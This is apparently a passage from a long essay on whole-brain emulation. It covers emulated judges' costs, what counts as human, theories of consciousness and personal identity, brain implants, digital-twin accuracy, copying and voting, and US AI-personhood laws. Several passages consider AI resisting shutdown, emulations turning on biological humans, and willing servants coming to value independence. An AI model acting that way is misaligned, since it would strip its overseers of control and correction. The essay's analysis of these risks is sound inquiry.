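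Governments might also lose interest in checking how emulations are treated. They protect their citizens partly because citizens can vote, strike or rebel, while an emulation on a private server can do none of these without its owner's consent. An emulation that controlled a power grid would have more bargaining power, but its owner could still reset it to a state saved before the dispute. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, proposed giving emulations legal ownership of their hardware, along with encryption and tamper-resistant machines. These measures would also help clients, because they would prevent an owner from secretly resetting an emulated judge and rerunning her case. But somebody would have to buy thousands of chips for her, and encrypted computing would probably raise her running costs.

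### Where demand could outlast the cost gap

Jobs that must be staffed around the clock are a poor market for emulations, because living people can fill them in pairs. Demand is more likely to last where the work takes few hours, a mistake would be ruinous, and a living person can't do the job.

The companies' dispute meets these conditions if the judge is dead and both sides would accept no one else. Treaty inspection might qualify too. A living inspector can't forget what he saw at a secret weapons site, but an emulated one could examine the site and then be restored to an earlier saved state, as in Shulman's proposal for joint inspection teams. Software could do the same job for much less, but each state might suspect the other of tampering with it. At 200 hours a year, the emulated inspector would cost $8 million, a small sum in a defence budget. The states would still have to guard the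 computer running the emulation together.

A founder might also want her emulation to settle disputes in her charity long after her death. If the trustees consulted it for 50 hours a year, the running cost would be $2 million, plus $840,000 for storage. Over a century it would experience about seven months, so its character would have little chance to drift, and small errors in its update rules would matter much less than in a full-time job. But it would know very little about the world it was making decisions for, and would depend on whoever briefed it.

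Customers like these could give an existing emulation occasional work, but they probably couldn't pay to create one. If the judge heard 20 cases a year and each brought in $10 million more than her computing cost, she would need 20 years to repay even the cheaper scan, at $4 billion. The research needed to make that scan useful would cost billions more, and someone would have to fund it for reasons other than this demand.

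## Cases between a human and an AI

Some clients would pay for the judge's emulation only because they believed it was the judge, or because they wanted a human to decide their case. Even if it ruled well, it might be neither the judge nor a human. If a paralysed man with a brain implant and an AI trained on his old emails each sent a letter in his name, it would be easy to say which of them was human. An emulation is harder to classify, as are versions its owner has edited or compressed.

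### Eight cases and five tests

The cases in the table run roughly from human to AI. A person with a brain implant has a device that reads signals from the brain and passes them to a computer. In part-by-part replacement, which nobody has done, engineers would replace pieces of a living brain with electronics until none of the original remained. The faithful, edited and distilled emulations come next, followed by behavioural imitation, brain-inspired AI and ordinary software AI.

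Five tests help to separate them:

- human body: a living human organism supports the mind
- unbroken brain process: activity that began in a human brain has continued without stopping
- copied brain structure: the system has one person's neurons and connections, or working copies of them
- matching memories and character: it remembers, decides and reacts as that person would
- origin in a human life: its memories and habits come from one person's experience

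| Case | Human body | Unbroken brain process | Copied brain structure | Matching memories and character | Origin in a human life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a brain implant | Yes | Yes | Has the original | Yes | Yes |
| Brain replaced part by part | Yes, unless it moves to a computer | Yes, if every part works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faithful emulation | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edited emulation | No | No | Mostly | Depends on the edits | Yes |
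| Distilled emulation | No | No | Little or none | Perhaps, over short stretches | Yes, through the full emulation |
| Behavioural imitation | No | No | No | Weakly so far | Only through records |
| Brain-inspired AI | No | No | General principles only | No | No |
| Ordinary software AI | No | No | No | No | No, though it may learn from many people's writing |

The tests can conflict. Suppose the scan had not harmed the judge, and years later she had advanced dementia while her emulation still heard cases. She would pass the tests for body, process and origin, but the emulation would match her old memories and character far better. Her family would have no doubt that she was the human, but the companies might still prefer the emulation's ruling.

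Some of these disagreements are about facts. Former colleagues could question an edited emulation to find out whether it remembered a case, and engineers could check whether a distilled network contained any of her wiring. Other disagreements are about what "human" means, and would remain after everyone had agreed on the facts. A faithful emulation isn't human if the word means a living member of the species, but it is if the word means a mind that grew out of a human life, and no experiment could show that either use is wrong.

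The test for an unbroken process requires both measurement and judgment, because instruments can detect whether brain activity stopped but not whether stopping matters. In some operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity ceases, and people still regard the patient who wakes up as the same person. A pause alone therefore doesn't seem to end a person, but an emulation also restarts on entirely different material.

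Whether an emulation is conscious, whether it is the same person as the original, and whether it is human are separate questions. A patient in a permanent coma is human but probably not conscious. The judge's identical twin would be human and conscious, but a different person. A dog is conscious but not human. The emulation could be conscious without being the judge, and on some views it could be the judge but no longer be human.

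### Whether an emulation would be conscious

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that a good enough copy would be conscious. He imagines tiny machines that each attach to one neuron, learn to reproduce its behaviour and then take its place. The remaining neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person behaves as she would have done and still says she is conscious. Her experience could vanish suddenly, fade away or stay as it was.

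If one replacement made her experience vanish, engineers could repeat that replacement in ten smaller steps. Her experience would either fade over those steps or vanish at one of them, and they could divide that step again. If it never faded, a single neuron, or a piece of one, would eventually have to make the difference between full experience and none, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If it did fade, at some stage she might see only in black and white while sincerely describing the colours of a sunset. He finds it hard to believe that a conscious person could be so wrong about her own experience. He concludes that, most plausibly, her experience would stay the same, and consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another rather than on what they are made of. Although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, a simulated computer really does compute, and he thinks consciousness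 is like computing in this respect.

The argument assumes that every replacement works perfectly, so she will report no change whatever happens to her experience, and her reports are no evidence either way. The argument then rests on how strange it would be for someone's experience to fade without her noticing. Anyone who thinks living tissue produces experience can accept that strangeness. Chalmers also expects most people to drop their doubts once friends with partly replaced brains are behaving normally. He is probably right, but people's beliefs would not show whether their friends' experience had survived.

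Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, compares three theories of consciousness. On the higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. On the global workspace theory, it is conscious when many mental processes, such as speech and reasoning, can use it. Software could meet either condition, so both theories would allow a conscious emulation. The biological theory would not, because it requires the particular machinery of living brains, including its mixture of electrical and chemical signals.

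One argument for the biological theory comes from an old experiment in which people glimpse three rows of four letters. If a cue then picks out a row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four of the twelve. The philosopher Ned Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve but had access to only a few, so access can't be what makes a state conscious. But a cue could have brought out any of the letters, so in one sense they were all accessible. And even if the access theories are wrong, it doesn't follow that only living tissue can be conscious. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a serious possibility. Nobody can yet tell the companies whether the emulated judge would experience anything.

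### Whether it would be the same person

A conscious emulation might still be a different person from the original. If the judge were killed, she would die even if a molecule-for-molecule twin lived on with the same memories. Chalmers uses this kind of case to show that an exact copy doesn't guarantee survival, then gives two arguments with opposite conclusions about emulation.

Suppose a harmless scan of a man named Dave produces a digital copy. Most people would say that the man who walks out of the laboratory is Dave and keeps his house and friends, while the copy is someone new. If the copy isn't Dave when the original survives, it is hard to see how killing the original would turn the copy into him, so a scan that destroys the brain would kill Dave.

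Suppose engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. One month's change seems too small to end his life, so he is still Dave after each month, including the 100th, when nothing of the original brain is left. Doing the work in hours or minutes instead of years doesn't seem to change this. Replacing everything at once is the limit of speeding up the process, so Dave should survive that too.

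The two conclusions can't both be true. Someone who thinks Dave survives can answer the first argument by saying that the harmless scan splits Dave and he lives on as both. Someone who thinks he dies can say that the intermediate stages matter. A ship stays the same ship if its crew replace the planks one by one, but a new ship built to the same plan does not become the old one. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before a destructive scan, and he is fairly confident only about gradual replacement. The argument from speed can also be reversed, so that a person who is sure instant replacement kills and agrees that speed makes no difference should conclude that slow replacement kills as well.

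Another theory holds that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. The judge would then survive as her emulation if the scan killed her, but not if it left her unharmed. Chalmers points out that this makes survival depend on things outside the person. The problem is worse with software, because a technician in another building could end her life by switching on a second machine. If her owner started two identical copies at the same moment, neither would be the closest, so she would not survive as either.

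Philosophers' answers to such cases depend heavily on their theories of personal identity. Respondents to the 2009 survey considered a machine that destroys a person and builds a duplicate elsewhere. Chalmers reports that among those who think psychological continuity makes someone the same person, 67% called this survival and 22% called it death. Among those who think a person is a biological organism or brain, 12% called it survival and 70% called it death. They all had the same description of the machine, so more facts about it would probably not have made them agree.

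Chalmers also considers reconstructive uploading, in which a superintelligent AI rebuilds a dead person's mind from brain scans, genes, videos, writings and other people's memories. An optimist would say that a rebuilt Einstein had woken from a long coma, while a pessimist would call him a copy. That question arises only if the AI gets the brain right, and Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that records of a life hold less information than a brain does. Chalmers replies that the known structure of human brains would narrow the possibilities. But that might still leave millions of different brains that could have produced the same letters and lectures, and the AI would have no way to check whether the one it built was Einstein's.

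In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit thinks that arguments like these go wrong by assuming that there is always a yes-or-no answer. He imagines operations that replace different proportions of a person's cells with exact duplicates. She clearly survives if 1% are replaced, but replacing 100% seems to produce only a replica. If there were always an answer, then at some percentage in between, perhaps 49%, replacing a few more cells would mean that she died instead of surviving. Nobody could find that percentage, because whoever woke from the operation would believe that she was the original.

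Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range it is an "empty question" whether the person survives. He compares this to a club that stops meeting, after which some people start meeting years later under the same name and rules. Someone who knew all of this could still ask whether it was the same club, but would only be asking what to call it. On this view, a person is a series of thoughts and experiences linked by memory and other causes, with no separate self that must be either present or absent.

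Parfit finds support in patients whose brain hemispheres were surgically disconnected. In his simplified version of the experiments, such a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. When asked to name the only colour he can see, he writes "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other. Parfit thinks this one person has two streams of awareness, so belonging to a single self can't explain the unity of each stream. He calls this a strong argument against a separate self, though not a refutation.

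Cases with branching copies test whether people can accept Parfit's conclusion. In a case that Parfit (1987) describes elsewhere, a new kind of scanner copies him without killing him, and he meets his replica. He then learns that he is about to die, and the replica tells him not to worry because it will look after his children and finish his book. Parfit thinks his prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. He says the same about an imagined person whose two brain halves go into two new bodies. Neither resulting person would be the original, but he thinks this would be no worse for her than surviving in the usual way. He admits that this is hard to believe.

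Parfit's view is convenient for the companies. If they know how accurately the emulation reproduces the judge's memories, character and brain, they don't also need to settle whether it is "really" her. But Parfit's replicas consist of living cells, so their consciousness isn't in doubt. It is uncertain whether the emulation is conscious, and the companies can't settle that by choosing what to call it.

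### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Mandelbaum mainly objects that a copy of the brain's wiring, or connectome, would omit much of what makes someone the person she is. It doesn't record serotonin, dopamine or the other chemicals that change how neurons behave. These chemicals can turn a whole circuit on or off, and in the worm C. elegans they affect every neuron and synapse. A connectome also omits steroid hormones. A drug can make a person sleepy, calm or excited without changing any connections, as far as anyone knows.

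Mandelbaum therefore thinks supporters of emulation must either accept the biological theory and give up on conscious emulations, or look for the important functions below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. The second option would require much more data, and copying every molecule would be hopeless as an engineering project. The emulation might also have the wrong temperament. A woman known for her energy could come out sluggish, and he doubts that such a copy would be her.

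This is a strong objection to copying only the connectome, which few emulation researchers now propose. A faithful emulation would include whatever chemistry the judge's character depends on, so the objection to it is mostly that it would cost more and take longer.

Mandelbaum also argues that emulations without feelings might do nothing. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and a mind that wanted nothing would have no reason to start work. Its owners would have a computer that they didn't know how to operate. The emulation might not even have beliefs, if part of what makes something a belief is that it combines with desires to produce action.

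That conclusion doesn't follow if the copy works, because the emulation would then act as the judge did, whether or not it felt anything. Mandelbaum could deny that it really wanted anything, but the companies would still get their ruling. If its makers had left out the chemistry, the emulation might sit idle, but then everyone would see that the copy had failed.

### What brain implants do now

Fairly few people have brain implants of this kind, and counts vary. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* cites one review that found 67 people with implants in long-term trials from 1998 to 2023 and another, with broader criteria, that found 214. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* identified 80 people with implants for lost movement or speech. Only 18% of the 112 studies it reviewed assessed clinical outcomes,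 so researchers know more about how well the devices decode signals than about how much they help.

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an enthusiast site's summary of the company's own announcements. Several could control a cursor about as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse, and some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that by late November the company claimed more than 30 participants. American regulators had just allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The implant is still experimental, and it doesn't restore movement or natural speech.

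In March, China approved a brain implant called NEO for commercial sale. Dhawan (2026), in *China’s First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*, describes it as the first invasive implant for movement to reach routine use anywhere. Its eight sensors rest on the brain's outer membrane and control an inflatable glove that helps people with spinal injuries use their hands. IBTimes UK's *China Beats Elon Musk* reports 36 trial participants, including a man who regained enough control to write his name. By mid-July, the first patient had received the approved version in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026).

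Other implants decode attempted speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* follows a man with ALS who relied on people who had learned to understand him and could communicate only about seven words a minute. He received 256 electrodes in 2023 and has since used them on his own to speak and to move a cursor. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* describes work with three people to decode speech and gestures together.

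In the closest connection so far between a brain and software AI, one Neuralink participant can use his implant to give orders to an AI agent, Grok, which then carries out tasks on his computer. He has also phoned his wife, using a synthetic voice that spoke the words the software decoded. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink hasn't published how accurately or reliably any of this works.

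Giving orders to an agent through an implant doesn't make the man less human than someone who types them. Some philosophers hold that a phone can be part of its owner's mind, and on their view most people are already partly machine. Either way, his own brain still does his thinking. The implants described here mostly read signals, though some others also send back a sense of touch. None of them replaces a working part of the brain with a copy, so replacing a brain part by part remains a thought experiment.

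### How well AI imitates individuals

Early results for behavioural imitations, which researchers often call digital twins, seemed good. In 2024 Park and colleagues built imitations of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. The imitations scored 85% on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. Because people don't always repeat their own answers, the score is the share of a person's answers that the imitation matched, divided by the share that the person repeated when asked again. If someone repeated 80% of her answers and the imitation matched 68% of them, the score would be 68 divided by 80, or 85%.

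A high score of this kind can come from knowing what most people think. If 90 people in 100 support a policy, an imitation that always says yes will match 90 of them without having learned anything about anyone. Correlation is a harder test because it measures whether the imitations' answers rise and fall with people's real answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which also describes the interview study, found an average correlation of only 0.20 between imitations and the people they copied. Squaring 0.20 gives 0.04, so the imitations accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. They were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no personal information. The two studies used different questions and materials, so the drop from 85% to 0.20 doesn't mean that imitations got worse.

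The newest test reached a similar result for personality. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) examined whether models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would, given either samples of those people's writing or their scores on five broad traits. In many trials, the answers stayed close to those of the average person, or to the model's built-in estimate of the average. This can keep the average error low, since most people are near the average, but it gives poor predictions for unusual people. GPT-4, released in 2023, did best, but it succeeded only on some traits. Newer models may do better, but they could also just get better at predicting the average.

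The judge left thirty years of rulings, which is far more evidence about her work than a questionnaire provides. But an imitation trained on them might look impressive for the same misleading reason. If most experienced judges would agree with her in 85 cases out of 100, an imitation of a typical judge would match her about 85% of the time, but the companies want her for the other 15 cases. A useful test would therefore use only cases where she and her colleagues disagreed and whose rulings the imitation had never seen.

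### One continuous range or separate kinds

As of 2026, nobody has built any of the cases in the middle of the table. People with implants pass all five tests, while existing imitations fail the first three and do poorly on the fourth. The evidence so far therefore supports treating humans and imitations as separate kinds. It doesn't show that they behave alike, except in the loose sense that an imitation behaves like people in general. Better imitations won't necessarily close the gap, because an imitation could learn to predict every ruling the judge would make and still have none of her brain's structure.

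Engineers could later build intermediate cases along continuous ranges. They could replace 10% of a brain or 60%, and edit an emulation once or a thousand times. They could also combine emulation with imitation. If a team measured 95% of the judge's update rules and trained the other 5% on her old rulings, the result would be mostly a copy of her brain. If they measured only 5% and trained the rest, it would rely heavily on imitation, even if it kept her wiring. Parfit's reasoning applies to the versions in between, where the makers could know every proportion and still have to choose what to call the result.

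These ranges don't form a single scale from human to AI, because the five tests can vary separately. A brain replaced part by part and then moved to a computer could end up running exactly the same program as a faithful emulation and differ from it only in its history. A distilled emulation and a behavioural imitation might also be the same kind of network, the first trained on an emulated judge's answers and the second on a living judge's published rulings. An inspector might not be able to tell which was which without the training records.

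## Who would count as human in the longer term

Courts could treat a single emulated judge as an exception, but not a million emulations that owned houses, edited themselves and made new minds, because every election, inheritance and criminal trial would need a rule about who counted as human. There are at least four candidate rules, and the judge would count as human under some but not others.

### Four answers

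The simplest rule is that humans are the members of the species Homo sapiens. It has the great merit of requiring no test of ability, so a newborn, a man in a coma and a woman with advanced dementia all count in full. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that states already favour their own citizens over needier foreigners, and that a species might claim a similar right to favour its own members. They also warn that people once defended racial oppression in much the same way. The rule gives some odd results, since it counts an embryo with no memories as human but excludes the judge's emulation, which would have sixty years of them. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that the states it examines, Idaho and Utah, deny legal personhood to AI but have declared embryos to be people.

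Someone who values the judge for her memories, promises and friendships might instead count as human anyone continuous with a human life. Bostrom and Shulman think a person could survive as an emulation, much like waking from a coma. If so, it would be harsh to take away her rights because she now runs on different material. This rule excludes software AI, however clever. But it includes everything that develops from her through small changes, even an edited version that no longer remembers being a judge.

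A broader rule would count any descendant that carries on human values or ways of thinking. People who care about the world 10,000 years from now probably care more about whether its inhabitants love their children and tell jokes than about whether they have biological bodies. Software AI that had learned kindness from human writing could qualify, while an emulation edited to care only about output might not. The rule is hard to apply because people disagree about which values should count, and humans have long been cruel as well as kind.

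The fourth answer is that moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count for their own sake, shouldn't depend on being human. If two minds feel the same pain, it is hard to explain why the one in a biological brain matters more. This view would protect dogs, emulations and any software that can suffer. It makes the definition of "human" less important, but applying it requires knowing which minds can feel, and nobody has a way to find that out.

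### Caplan and Hanson on a world of emulations

In June 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib how he valued different futures. On a scale from 0 for the worst case to 10 for the best, Hanson gave 2 to a future in which people never build any AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave 5 to a future that reaches the age of emulations and so has a decent chance of continuing. He would lower that score to 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year later.

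Caplan replied that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that even an infinite population of emulations wouldn't make up for it. Hanson answered in the comments that a tenth of a point is a huge harm when the scale covers the value of the entire future. He added that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who think a mind has to be made of particular atoms to matter.

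The disagreement is partly about facts. In another Econlib post, Caplan asked why "mere simulations" would be conscious at all. If they aren't, nobody in a world of only emulations can enjoy anything. Someone who scores that outcome at zero but otherwise accepts Hanson's numbers should prefer emulations without people to people without AI only if she thinks emulations are at least 41% likely to be conscious, because 41% of 4.9 is about 2.

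Proof that emulations were conscious wouldn't end the argument, though. One reader imagined waking up to find that everyone had moved into a computer, with their minds unchanged and cheap robot bodies available. Anyone who cares only about minds should see little wrong with this. In Hanson's extinction case, however, billions of people might die while copies of others carried on. Another reader suggested that emulations could build sperm and egg cells and bring biological humans back, but that wouldn't bring back anyone who had died. Caplan could accept that emulations are conscious and still say that new lives don't compensate for those deaths. Hanson's 4.9 makes sense only if new lives very nearly do compensate for them, which is a moral claim that no experiment could confirm.

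Caplan also thought that emulations would be more dangerous the more human they were. He expected employers to copy robot-like people, in which case emulations would differ little from other AI and biological humans would stay in charge. Emulations with ordinary human psychology might turn on biological humans, a rich minority that no longer contributed to the economy. The faster the emulations ran, the greater this risk would be. If each generation of emulations had a 0.1% chance of starting such a conflict, the chance of one within a human generation would be 63% at 1,000 times human speed, because 1,000 generations of emulations would pass in that time. At five times human speed, the limit estimated earlier, it would be 0.5%.

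### Whether emulations would leave a longer human legacy

Hanson has another reason for wanting emulations to arrive before AGI. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, he argues that emulations would do human jobs more cheaply than people, so designers would have less reason to give those jobs to software of any given quality. Systems for trade, work and politics would then suit human minds for longer. Emulations would also be better than people at taking emulations apart and reusing the pieces, so later software would inherit more human features.

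Hanson measures "longer" in doublings of the world economy, not in years. An economy growing by 3% a year takes about 1,170 years to double fifty times. If it doubled every month, as Hanson thinks an emulation economy might, fifty doublings would take just over four years, so the extra legacy could be that short. Caplan doubts that the economy will ever double in as little as a year.

A reader of Hanson's post asked what lasting influence horses had had on transport. Horses did much of the world's hauling for thousands of years, but motor transport has kept little from them except the word "horsepower". One reply was that horses' needs were so close to human needs that people hadn't changed much to accommodate them. This supports Hanson's argument a little, because people have built schools, contracts and parliaments around the peculiarities of human minds, so humans have more to pass on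 than horses did.

People built stables and water troughs for horses and got rid of most of them once the horses had gone, but they kept the roads because passengers still needed them. Similarly, courtrooms would remain after their judges were replaced if the people bringing disputes still wanted hearings they could follow, but two software companies might settle a dispute without one. So even if emulations arrived first and were useful workers for a time, they would prolong the human legacy mainly while they, or biological people, remained customers, owners and voters.

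### Equal moral status and unequal needs

Shulman and Bostrom's paper supports two principles for deciding what emulations are owed. Together, they hold that two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. A faithful, conscious emulation of the judge would then matter as much as she did. The principles give much less guidance about minds unlike any human's.

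Equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, because needs differ. Shulman and Bostrom worry about "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more wellbeing than people do from the same resources. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. A strict utilitarian might then give everything to the digital minds and let humanity die out. People who reject utilitarianism would still face the basic-income problem described earlier.

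At the costs estimated earlier, emulations have the opposite problem, since even a distilled one needs far more resources than most people do. The danger would come from minds that are much cheaper to run than these emulations.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds could greatly increase the total resources available. The deal would be hard to maintain once one side vastly outnumbers the other. One suggestion is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it.

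That would mean designing minds to consent. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a new AI some preferences, so there may be no natural default for them to respect. But an emulation's default is whatever the scanned person wanted, so editing the judge to cherish other people's privileges would be more like altering an adult than designing a child.

### One citizen and 1,000 copies

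Shulman and Bostrom test a rule for digital minds by asking whether people would accept it for themselves. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely step in. They might issue a limited number of permits, or require parents to deposit enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, governments would also have to stop them from winning elections that way, perhaps by making each person share one vote with her copies.

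Suppose a town of 10,000 voters rejects a new airport by 5,200 votes to 4,800. One supporter of the airport, an emulation with full citizenship, then makes 1,000 copies of herself and demands another vote. If each copy can vote and nobody changes their mind, the airport is approved by 5,800 votes to 5,200.

| Rule | For | Against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote shared by all 1,001 | 4,800 | 5,200 | Copies may come to disagree |
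| One vote each | 5,800 | 5,200 | Money can buy voters |
| One vote each, with a limit of one copy | 4,801 | 5,200 | The state controls reproduction |

Buying an election this way might be cheap. At $30 an hour, running 1,000 distilled copies for the 24 hours around the vote would cost $720,000, and she would need only 401 of them to win. Running 1,000 full emulations for the same period would cost $960 million. If new copies had to wait five years before voting, 1,000 distilled copies would cost about $1.3 billion.

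A shared vote seems less fair as the copies' interests diverge, even if all 1,001 think alike on the day of the copying. Twenty years later, one might work at the airport and another live under the flight path, and each would have about a thousandth of her neighbour's voting power. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that democracies will have to give up either "one person, one vote" or unregulated copying. Regulating copying seems better, because it doesn't create a class of adults with almost no vote. But inspectors would have to enforce the limit, and the original might make her copies abroad. Bostrom and Shulman would allow a state to restrict the political power of illegal copies. That would discourage people from making them, but it would also penalise the copies for something their maker did.

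Property raises similar problems. Suppose the citizen has $1 million, owes $600,000 and is copied 1,000 times. If every copy owned the whole million, copying would create money. Dividing everything equally would leave the original and each copy with about $999 and a debt of $599. If the original kept everything, the copies would remember earning the money but have none of it. And if several copies started at once from a scan that killed the person, there would be no original for a court to favour. The best protection is probably a contract made before the copying, which every copy would remember signing. For things that are hard to divide, such as a reputation or a patent, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies might share the rights.

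If one copy commits fraud a year after the copying, without help from the others, she alone should answer for it, even if the others might have done the same in her place, because courts punish people for what they do. A fraud committed before the copying is harder to deal with, because all 1,001 remember committing it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the law already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and think related copies might share responsibility in the same way. Giving each of them a five-year sentence would add up to 5,005 years for one fraud. Dividing five years among them would give each less than two days, too little to deter anyone. Jailing only one would let a criminal make a copy to serve her sentence. Joint repayment to the victim is easier to arrange, because the copies can split the amount owed.

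### What the law says now

At present an emulation would probably have no right to vote or own property. A legal person can hold rights and duties, and doesn't have to be human. Corporations, for example, can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two main theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, anything that has legal rights or duties is a legal person. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of particular rights and duties.

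Since 2022, twelve American states have considered bills to rule out personhood for AI, and four have passed them, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a 2026 overview: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. None of the four laws mentions brain emulations, and no court has applied them to one, so the readings below are interpretations.

Tennessee's law, passed in 2026, is the hardest for an emulation to avoid. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), a bill-tracking page, gives the enacted rule that "person" in the state's code doesn't include AI, a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine. Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025), the text as filed, contains the same list and keeps corporations as persons. The rule would exclude an emulation because it is a software program, even if its memories are human. The sponsors were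 worried about other things, and Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions robots appointed as chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office.

Utah's law leaves more room for argument. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, lawmakers and rule-making agencies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI or inanimate objects. It defines a human being as a member of Homo sapiens, but it doesn't define AI. The judge's lawyers could argue that her intelligence is natural, since her makers copied it from a brain, and that something able to hear a case isn't inanimate. The ban also covers any nonhuman member of a "taxonomic domain", one of the broadest groupings of living things. That clause could apply to her only if she belonged to such a group, and then her species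 would presumably be Homo sapiens. But a court would more likely decide that a mind running on 20,000 chips is AI.

The same argument could be made in Idaho, where the legislature's *Personhood Status* (2022) denies personhood to AI and inanimate objects without defining either. The law preserves the status of corporations and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who thinks the ban conflicts with the personhood of corporations run by AI. An emulation might control property through such a company without being a person herself, but her position would depend on whoever owned the company.

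The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* excludes AI and inanimate objects from the general definition of "person". The state's *Other general definitions* describes an individual as a human being, without mentioning a species. Liebman explains that the exclusion only governs how the state's laws are read and doesn't forbid anyone to grant personhood. A later law could presumably give emulations some rights without repealing the exclusion.

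Other states may go further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI from personhood and also declare it nonsentient. Its definition of AI begins with any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions such as learning, which nearly describes an emulation. The bill was still in a House committee in March 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill that month by 94 votes to 2.

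Legislatures can repeal these laws and courts can strike them down, so The Regulatory Review's objection that they close the question permanently is too strong. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, asked a court to strike down Utah's law, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional. But emulations would not be able to vote for repeal. While the laws stand, liability for a copy's fraud would probably fall on whoever owned or ran it. If the judge owned the rights to her own scan, her heirs might inherit her emulation as property.

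### Declining to create minds that want freedom

Societies could avoid many of these conflicts by refusing to create minds that seek self-determination. Such minds would want to own themselves, choose their work and go on existing, and they might demand wages and votes. People could grant those demands out of sympathy and then lose control of the economy and elections, even if the new minds shared their values. A mind content to serve wouldn't make such demands or compete for power, though it would still need protection from cruelty if it could suffer.

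This policy would rule out a faithful emulation of the judge, who would object to being owned. It would allow software AI, and perhaps emulations of unusually compliant people, similar to the robot-like workers Caplan expected. The main moral objection is that creating a being that wants only to serve is itself an abuse, like breeding people to be contented slaves. The objection seems more serious for an edited emulation than for software trained from scratch, because the editing would remove wishes that somebody had.

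There would also be strong demand for the minds a ban would forbid. Some people will want to upload themselves, and a family that asks for a convincing copy of a dead mother may get one that doesn't want to be switched off. Minds that seek freedom might also appear by accident. Software with long-term goals could resist being shut down because that would stop it from finishing its work, and willing servants that can revise their own preferences might come to value independence. If a ban failed, digital minds could have their own territory and no vote in human countries. That would protect human elections only as long as the more powerful side respected the border.

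### Whether a fixed definition could last

Suppose everyone agreed to define humans by their likeness to today's people, and each generation of emulations kept 99% of its parents' character on some accepted measure. After 69 generations, just under half the original character would remain. If the definition admitted anyone close enough to an existing human, all 69 generations and their descendants would count as human. If it instead required half the original character, the 68th generation would count but its children would not, although they differed from their parents by only 1%.

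The definition of "human" would influence which minds people made, because competition would favour minds on whichever side of it was more advantageous. If human status brought a minimum wage and limits on copying, employers would want minds that fell just short of it. If it brought votes, political parties would want minds that barely qualified. Designers would learn to satisfy the definition's wording without serving its purpose.

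Species membership would probably remain the most stable criterion, because it depends on bodies and descent rather than on how anyone thinks. But it might eventually describe only a small group with little influence, while most of the minds that owned property or made decisions had no legal category. Continuity with a human life would last as a label, but the minds it covered might eventually have almost nothing in common.

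Lawmakers could instead write separate rules for protection from suffering, ownership and voting, as the bundle theory allows. An emulation might be legally protected from torture from its first day, own property once its debts were settled, and vote only after living apart from its copies for some years. Lawmakers could then change one rule without reopening the others. Bostrom and Shulman similarly advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that might leave people unwilling to reverse them.

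They also suggest letting saved earlier versions of a mind approve or veto later changes after seeing the effects. The judge's descendants could wake her first emulation before each round of editing and ask whether the previous round had gone too far. She would be a useful check on the first few rounds. By the fiftieth, she might not understand the minds she was judging, and those minds would decide whether to wake her again.
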